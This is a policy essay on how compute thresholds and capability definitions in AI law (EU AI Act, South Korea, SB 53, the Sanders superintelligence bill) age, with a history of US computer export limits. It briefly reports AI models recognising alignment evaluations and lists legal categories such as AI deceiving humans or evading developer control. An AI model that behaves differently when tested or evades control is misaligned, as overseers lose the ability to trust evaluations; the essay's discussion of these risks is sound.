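In July 2026, legislators passed the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. They could have changed the threshold themselves but left Article 51 as it was. They rewrote parts of Article 97, but the new text still lists the power to amend the threshold, with the same five-year period from August 2024.

The regulation also gave the Commission a new duty to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These acts concern high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Where those laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements to avoid duplication. The delegated acts must specify which systems and requirements are affected and under what conditions, and may not reduce the overall level of protection.

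A deadline makes this duty easier to enforce than the one in Article 51(3). The Commission had until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting biocides, which are chemicals used to kill pests and germs. It missed the deadline, and in 2015 the General Court ruled in Sweden's favour. Sweden only had to show that the Commission had not adopted the criteria on time. A government that sued over the 10^25 threshold would first have to persuade the court that a change had become necessary.

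### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 places safety duties on companies whose AI systems reach a training compute threshold set by presidential decree. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

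South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. The duties apply only if a system meets that threshold, uses the most advanced technology of its time, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. In the EU, crossing the threshold alone triggers the presumption, and it is up to the provider to rebut it.

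South Korea's government can change the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so it can quickly correct or weaken the threshold. The responsible ministry drafts an amendment and normally gives the public at least 40 days to comment. The Ministry of Government Legislation then reviews the draft, the cabinet deliberates on it, and the president signs it. Legislators who disagree with the change have to pass a statute, whereas in the EU either Parliament or the Council can block a change by objecting.

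The statute still limits what the president can do. Article 75 of South Korea's constitution allows a decree to cover only matters that a statute has delegated within a specific scope, and Article 32 of the Act lets the president set an amount of compute. The president can raise or lower that amount but cannot replace it with a capability test. If a dangerous system were found below the threshold, the government would have to lower the figure for every company or ask the National Assembly to amend the Act. The European Commission, by contrast, could designate that one model without changing the threshold.

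## How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

Within two years, a compute threshold can end up covering a very different set of models from the one intended. Developers spend more on training each year, so more models exceed a fixed threshold. They also find better methods, so a model of a given ability needs less compute and can fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold corrects for growing budgets but exempts more of the efficient models. Lowering it covers more of the efficient models but also more of those that the growing budgets produce.

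Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the law's purpose. They would have to raise it as the largest training runs grow to keep the law focused on the most advanced developers. If the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, they would have to lower the threshold as training a model with that ability takes less compute.

### Growing budgets push more models over the line

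The compute used to train leading models has grown about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to research cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). At that pace, the largest training run in two years will use about 20 times as much compute as the largest today.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute that would go into AI, estimating growth at 6.3-fold a year from past training runs and 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and spending. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily, for a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models. They then divided the training share among models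 of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
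|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. The two forecasts agree well, but both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other. Kumar and Manning also tested their own method, and their intervals contained every historical count they checked from 2020 to 2023. However, they had built the model with data from those same years, which weakens the test.

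Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it estimates have passed 10^25. The list has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, which fits a forecast of 45 by the end of that year. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, though several entries have no numerical estimate. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch infers some figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model listed at 6 × 10^25 could therefore be above or below California's threshold.

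A regulator's count would differ from Epoch's. Epoch counts a base model and the versions refined from it as one model, while a law may count them separately. Kumar and Manning note that some models on lists like Epoch's will never reach the European market, and that companies that modify other people's models may add to the total.

Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, with no upward trend through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But one unusually large run would raise the threshold for every developer. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would have excluded GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, by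 Epoch's estimates.

### Better algorithms let capable models stay under it

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines an efficiency gain as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Filtering the training data more carefully or changing the model's design can produce such a gain.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C operations today and that number falls by a factor of g each year, it will need C/g^t operations after t years. At the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. It will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after log 10 / log 6 years, or about 1.3.

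SB 53 became law in late September 2025. On this estimate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train then would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 by early December 2026.

The calculation assumes that the gain is steady, that it is the same at every scale and for every ability the law is meant to address, and that all developers share it. These assumptions are all doubtful. A better way of training models on code might greatly reduce the compute needed for hacking skills without doing the same for biology skills, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

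Estimates of the rate also vary widely. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on the initial training run, found a threefold yearly gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from a research nonprofit, cites that paper but estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain for models from 2023 to 2025, including refinements made after the initial run. The post measures "catch-up" progress, meaning the yearly drop in the compute developers need to match a level that someone has already reached.

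| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models drive the high estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*. If a developer uses extra compute to make up for weak methods, as the commenter thinks happened with Grok 3 and Llama, the next company to reach the same level will look extraordinarily efficient. This is a good reason not to treat the 60-fold estimate as the pace of research. The objection is less reassuring for lawmakers, because a capable model trained with little compute falls below the threshold whether or not its predecessor was wasteful.

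### What Anthropic's disclosure means for a law that starts at 10^26

Outdated thresholds became an actual problem for California on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial run, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts those stages too, so these models fall below its threshold, many of them by a considerable margin.

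The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan went further, saying a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26, even without limiting the speed of its own research. Compute would still matter a lot, since developers need it for experiments and for generating training data, but the size of one run would no longer indicate how capable the resulting model was.

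Anthropic is probably still covered, because a developer needs only one model above 10^26 operations to fall under the law. The disclosure concerned "most" models, and a commenter replying to backslashN guessed that the company's largest, sold as Mythos and Fable, had exceeded that number.

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and four with 6 × 10^25. Under SB 53, it must publish a safety framework, but it must make release disclosures and report incidents only for the largest model. Without that model, the company would have no obligations under SB 53, even though the other four would be just as capable as before. The EU's threshold, which the Commission has left at 10^25, would cover all five.

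The disclosure also casts doubt on the forecasts. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. If they also overestimate the compute behind other developers' models, fewer models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026 than the 24 to 30 in the two forecasts. California's list of covered models could then be short because the threshold misses frontier models, and an official who looked only at its length might conclude that the threshold was working.

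### Fine-tuning, distillation and inference

Some of the error comes from compute that a law doesn't count. Heim and Koessler advised stopping the count after the initial training run, which would now miss reinforcement learning, a major source of ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Epoch's compute estimates for the 3.5 and 3.7 versions are also almost equal, at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

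Like SB 53, the AI Act counts compute beyond the initial training run. A recital includes compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. But the fuller count only helps when refinements use a lot of compute, because a refinement that uses little barely raises the total even if it greatly improves the model.

Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". SB 53 does not mention the teacher's compute. On a plain reading, a student trained from scratch with 10^25 operations falls below the threshold even if its teacher used 10^27. The AI Act's recital would add the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, since those are synthetic data, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in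 June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. "Reasoning" models such as o1 work through a problem at length before answering, so the same model can solve harder problems if the user pays for more computation. Neither California nor the EU counts this use toward its threshold. Counting it would be difficult because the amount depends on customers, and the threshold would lose one of its main attractions, which is that compute can be known before training begins. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis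 on reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

### The dispute over lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for large developers should be 10^25, according to 机器之心. By October, a draft federal bill from the company was circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would have the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a standard close to SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The compute threshold would therefore determine which models were examined under the law, but a model would have to meet this much stricter test to be blocked.

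David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill reached too far. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes his fuller argument from 30 November. He argued that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would cover much weaker systems. Small firms and independent developers would then bear compliance costs that well-funded laboratories could absorb more easily.

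Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure weakened the first part of this argument. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of what they used, and a threshold near 10^27 would miss them.

The worry about small firms is more serious, and Kumar and Manning's forecast gives it some support. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the number of covered models at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77, and that larger number would more than double by 2028. But a developer can have several covered models, so fewer companies would be affected. Epoch's 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Others came from Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Mistral and Inflection were closer to the kind of firm Sacks had in mind.

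A size test could protect such firms, and Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If Congress copied SB 53's $500 million revenue test, a start-up with a 10^25 FLOP model would escape the heaviest duties, though it could still face lighter ones, as small frontier developers do in California. The burden of covering too many models also depends on what the law requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that federal legislation go beyond risk assessments to include audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development. Sacks's objection has little force against a duty to publish a few pages about each model, but more against a duty to host outside evaluators.

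Neither side has proposed a compute threshold that would last. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, cutting the threshold to a tenth makes up for about 1.3 years of progress, after which Congress or a state legislature would need to cut it again. A law that covered companies based on what they spend or earn would depend less on the compute threshold.

### How the 2024 debate looks now

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two before, and better data, distillation and extra computation at the time of use all improved a model without being counted in its training compute. Researchers could predict fairly well how additional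 compute would reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but not which abilities would appear as a result. Hooker concluded that nobody could justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the point where danger began. If governments used compute anyway, Hooker wanted regulators to update the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler, writing the same year, conceded much of this. They defended compute only as an initial filter and also expected governments to adjust the threshold. The main disagreement was over whether it would identify the right models.

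Events have supported Hooker on this question. By 2026 some frontier models were below the most widely used American threshold, and reinforcement learning had produced large gains that the size of the initial training run did not reflect. Heim and Koessler's advice to leave later training out of the count therefore now looks mistaken. Their practical point has held up better, since California, the EU and South Korea all still rely on compute. Even Anthropic, which showed how poorly 10^26 tracks capability, proposes a lower compute figure for deciding which large developers to cover.

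Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold as a first filter more than growing budgets do. When growing budgets push too many models over the threshold, regulators can inspect them more closely and release the harmless ones, though this takes staff time and paperwork. But if better algorithms keep a dangerous model below the threshold, nobody inspects it unless the law lets a regulator designate it individually, as EU law does.

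## Do capability definitions and testing rules last longer than compute numbers?

A definition based on what a model can do, what harm it might cause or who built it goes out of date more slowly than a compute number, but it is harder to apply because someone must decide whether a given model or company fits it. American legislators have mostly preferred the number. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reported that in March New York had dropped its clause on distilled models and its $100 million cost floor and adopted California's wording. Illinois's law and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also match California's wording.

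### Matching a model from 2024

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations would have "in 2024". The bill measured performance by the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) commonly used to assess leading general-purpose models.

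This clause accounted for better algorithms. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer in late 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 2.8 × 10^24. The clause would have covered the newer model without amendment.

But a developer would have struggled to tell whether the clause applied. It would have had to predict its model's performance before training, then compare that prediction with estimated scores for a model that nobody had built. Two honest companies could easily have disagreed. *Legal Considerations*, written in 2024, put the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

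The comparison would also have become harder to make. Once most new models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, developers move on to harder ones, and the benchmarks in common use in 2028 may have no scores from 2024. The clause would also have covered more and cheaper models each year, because the level of ability it required stayed fixed while the most advanced models improved. That would suit a law about dangerous abilities, provided that the 2024 level was dangerous, but not a law about the most advanced models.

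### Listing dangerous abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, describes the abilities it would prohibit. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other part of the definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

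Small differences in such wording can change which models are covered. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first part as covering a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. A model that equals professionals at law, programming and accounting, and at little else, might meet the sponsors' version but not Stan's.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and any one of them would be enough for a ban. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

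*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this list would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. The article concedes that "greatly accelerate" is open to debate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A court might or might not call that great acceleration, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

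This is a persuasive reading of the text. The sponsors could reply that they want to stop today's most advanced systems anyway. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and many ordinary chatbots can deceive people.

A developer could not be sure whether its system had a listed trait until after training and testing, and by then it would already have "developed" the system. The penalties run to 20 years in prison. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. The bill partly counters this by punishing reckless as well as intentional violations, since a company that suspected a trait and declined to test for it might well be reckless.

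The wording could also stop working over time, because "greatly accelerate" needs a baseline. Almost every new model would qualify if the baseline were research done without any AI, but even a much stronger model might not if the baseline were the previous year's research, which already relied on AI.

The bill still uses a compute number for a separate pause. Stan reports that this pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

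### Counting deaths and damage

SB 53 describes the harm it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
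- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

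The definition's thresholds of fifty deaths and $1 billion should last for decades. Changes in algorithms won't affect what fifty deaths means. The $1 billion is not adjusted for inflation, but at 3 percent a year it would take about 23 years to lose half its value. By contrast, at the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves in less than five months.

The list of conduct is more likely to go out of date. A criminal who directs an AI system step by step through a cyberattack is arguably supplying human oversight, so on a plain reading, $2 billion in damage from the attack would not count unless the model had also escaped someone's control. Ten thousand thefts of $200,000 each would also total $2 billion but might not count as a single incident. The exclusion for public information covers more each time someone publishes a dangerous method elsewhere.

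This definition doesn't determine whether SB 53 applies to a developer. It refers to frontier models, so coverage still depends on the 10^26 threshold, and the harm wording sets out which dangers the covered companies must manage. The harm wording would work badly as a test of coverage because there are no casualties to count before an incident, and *Legal Considerations* notes that risk is even harder to measure than capability. Relying on the threshold leaves a gap, however. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require another law.

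### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers rather than classify their models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

A company could answer that from its own budget. The answer would not depend on how it divided its compute among training runs, so Anthropic would almost certainly qualify even if none of its models had passed 10^26 operations. No one would have to decide how to count a training run that crashed and restarted, or learning that continues after release. A harder question is whether the law should also cover a small model built to a more efficient design that a covered model invented. States could answer such questions differently and so cover different models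 with the same compute number.

The main argument that rules for companies would last longer is that companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, and legislators without technical training can follow what those firms spend. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines product by product, because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. AI developers are more like banks, since their products also change quickly and some of their most serious risks, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, do not come from any one model.

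One objection is that a developer could spread its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. The paper replies that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if dangerous abilities spread, companies far behind the frontier could build models that help someone make a biological weapon. At the sixfold rate, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $8 million in two years, even if computing got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from such models. They argue that the leading firms would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose different or greater dangers. This is a reasonable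 case for using a spending test in a law about the frontier, but the test would suit a law about weapons poorly because it would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train.

The test also relies on a vague capability definition. It counts research as "covered" if the work is meant to produce models whose adaptability or reasoning is comparable to "typical human cognition" or better. The vagueness hardly matters for a company that does little besides build such models, but a large retailer or carmaker with a varied AI budget could argue for years about which of its research is covered.

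### Naming a benchmark in a statute

A legislature could try to make a capability definition precise by naming a benchmark and a pass mark. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, shows how quickly such a definition could become outdated. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent with a setup adapted for the company's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

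Suppose a statute passed in March had covered every model that scored above 75 percent. At first it would have covered no models. By November, whether it covered GPT-6.2 Astra would have depended on the test setup, which few drafters would have thought to specify when every model scored close to zero. Raising the pass mark would help only briefly, because a test on which models reach 100 percent can't distinguish between models in the next generation. The legislature would then have to pass a new statute with a new benchmark.

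A legal pass mark would also give developers a reason to aim just below it, for example by leaving out training that improves the score. Models also increasingly recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

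SB 1047 referred to "commonly used" benchmarks, which avoided tying the bill to one test. But a developer and the state could each have picked the benchmarks that suited them.

### Letting developers write the testing plan

Recent laws mostly leave the choice of tests to the developer. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses its models against them, and what safeguards it applies as a result. It must also cover security for unreleased models and risks from internal use of its models.

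The developer has to review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore replace an obsolete test without waiting for a legislature or an agency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the New York and Illinois measures and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

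Singer and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, attribute the appeal to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers prescribe tests too early, they may lock in bad ones, but if they wait, the public goes unprotected. The companies hold much of the expertise, so SB 53 has them design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, which should help lawmakers write better rules later. Lawmakers had also seen SB 1047 criticized for prescribing a technical measure. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

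California gave up a minimum standard. SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a developer must act, so a company could choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach, publish it and comply. It could also weaken a test that had become inconvenient, as long as it published a justification. Two companies can also test for the same danger in ways that nobody can compare.

Outside checks are limited too. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third-party assessors, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits and pre-training safety procedures in SB 1047. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state can penalise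 a developer for breaking its framework or making materially false statements about it, but has little power over one that honestly follows a weak framework.

A government could run the tests itself. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal testing and evaluation programme to give Congress data for overseeing AI. Officials could presumably replace an outdated test without a new statute, and they would not be testing their own product. They would need considerable technical skill, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say the government lacks. An outside technical standard could also set a common minimum, if someone wrote a detailed enough one.

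### Who decides what the words mean

A number settles most cases in advance, but someone has to interpret words such as "material", "greatly" and "reasonably be expected" in each case, and each law gives that job to somebody different. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgment about which risks are foreseeable and material. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a prosecutor and then a jury could end up deciding what it means to "greatly accelerate" research. In the EU, the Commission decides whether a model below the compute threshold has capabilities equivalent to "high-impact" ones.

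Vague wording is therefore a kind of delegation, and it can lack the safeguards of explicit delegation. An agency required by statute to define a term usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. A company interpreting "material" in its own framework has to do much less, and a court rules on the meaning only after a dispute.

An agency that clarified the words without explicit permission could be challenged in court. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical federal statute that includes SB 1047's equivalence clause but doesn't say who should calculate the matching amount of compute. If an agency published a figure each year to help developers, a company could sue on the grounds that the agency had exceeded its authority.

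The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to explicitly direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and a process for updating it regularly. Developers would then have a current, published test to apply, and Congress would not have to choose a benchmark. But a company couldn't apply the test until it had a trained model, so any duties during training would need another trigger, such as compute or spending.

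## What happened to earlier technology laws that fixed a number?

A number in a statute can go out of date within two years or last for more than thirty. In 1997 Congress set a threshold for computer exports that a home computer exceeded in 1999. In 1990 the UK Parliament limited research to embryos up to 14 days old, and that limit is still law. American laws on email, cars, banks and music recorders had more mixed histories.

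### Computer exports and the 2,000 MTOPS line

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because foreign militaries can use them to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, using a fixed formula. At first the department itself set the threshold for restricting exports. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, gives the threshold as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

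From 1996, US export rules set different limits for military and civilian buyers in 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a military user, or above 7,000 to a civilian. The exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had. In 1997 several computers were shipped without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

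Congress responded that November in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a listed country. Commerce and the other reviewing agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

The act let the President change the 2,000 figure. The President first had to report to Congress on whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. Any new level would take effect 180 days after the report.

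The notices helped the agencies catch some risky sales. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the first 13 months in *Export Controls* (1999). Exporters filed 938 notices, and the agencies let 828 sales go ahead. They demanded licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of these, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which blocked those sales. Nine of the objections concerned customers who had bought such computers before without a licence.

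The law also covered far more sales than officials had expected. A Commerce official had testified that companies were exporting about two such computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. The 938 notices averaged about 16 a week.

### How chips overtook the line

By October 1999 one chip could exceed the limit for a whole computer. A second GAO report that year, *Export Controls* (1999), listed a Motorola G4 processor at 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon at 2,130. Apple advertised its G4 desktop computer as a weapon, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*. The act required only notice and a ten-day wait for civilian buyers in most of the listed countries, so "ban" is too strong a word, but Congress had not meant to review sales of home computers.

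Presidents raised the level five times in under three years, and then replaced the unit.

| Level | Report to Congress | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS | (set by the act) | November 1997 |
| 6,500 MTOPS | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 MTOPS | February 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 MTOPS | August 2000 | February 2001 |
| 85,000 MTOPS | January 2001 | March 2001 |
| 190,000 MTOPS | January 2002 | March 2002 |
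| 0.75 weighted teraflops | February 2006 | April 2006 |

The six-month wait meant the statutory level was always behind. President Clinton reported the 28,000 level to Congress 16 days after the 12,500 level took effect, and reported the 85,000 level before the 28,000 level took effect.

The Commerce Department could change its own licensing threshold immediately. According to a record of the changes kept with a White House letter (2006), it raised that threshold for the listed countries to 28,000 MTOPS on 13 October 2000, but the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. For four and a half months, exporters had to give notice of sales that no longer needed a licence.

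A long wait also gives officials a reason to plan for chips that are not yet on sale. In July 1999, Clinton proposed levels of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS. GAO pointed out that these roughly matched the performance of computers with four and eight Intel processors that the industry expected in July 2000, about 6,250 and 12,250 MTOPS. A GAO official complained to the Senate that the government was relaxing controls because of anticipated rather than actual sales (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000).

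Clinton asked Congress to cut the wait to one month. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Fred Thompson, asked how short the review could become before Congress no longer had oversight of these decisions. In October 2000 Congress settled on 60 days.

The longer wait may have added little oversight. The July 1999 report covered only two of the three required subjects, omitting the effect on national security. GAO also found fault with the later reports, through the one in 2006, but every increase took effect. The act required the President to send a report and wait, and Congress could stop a change only by passing another law.

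Congress had also written 2,000 MTOPS into a separate section of the act, which told the Commerce Department to inspect every computer above that level after delivery. The President could not change that figure, so Clinton's 1999 proposal to raise the notification level would have left the inspection level at 2,000. Inspectors had checked only 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year, partly because China had refused visits until June 1998. Congress linked the two levels in October 1999.

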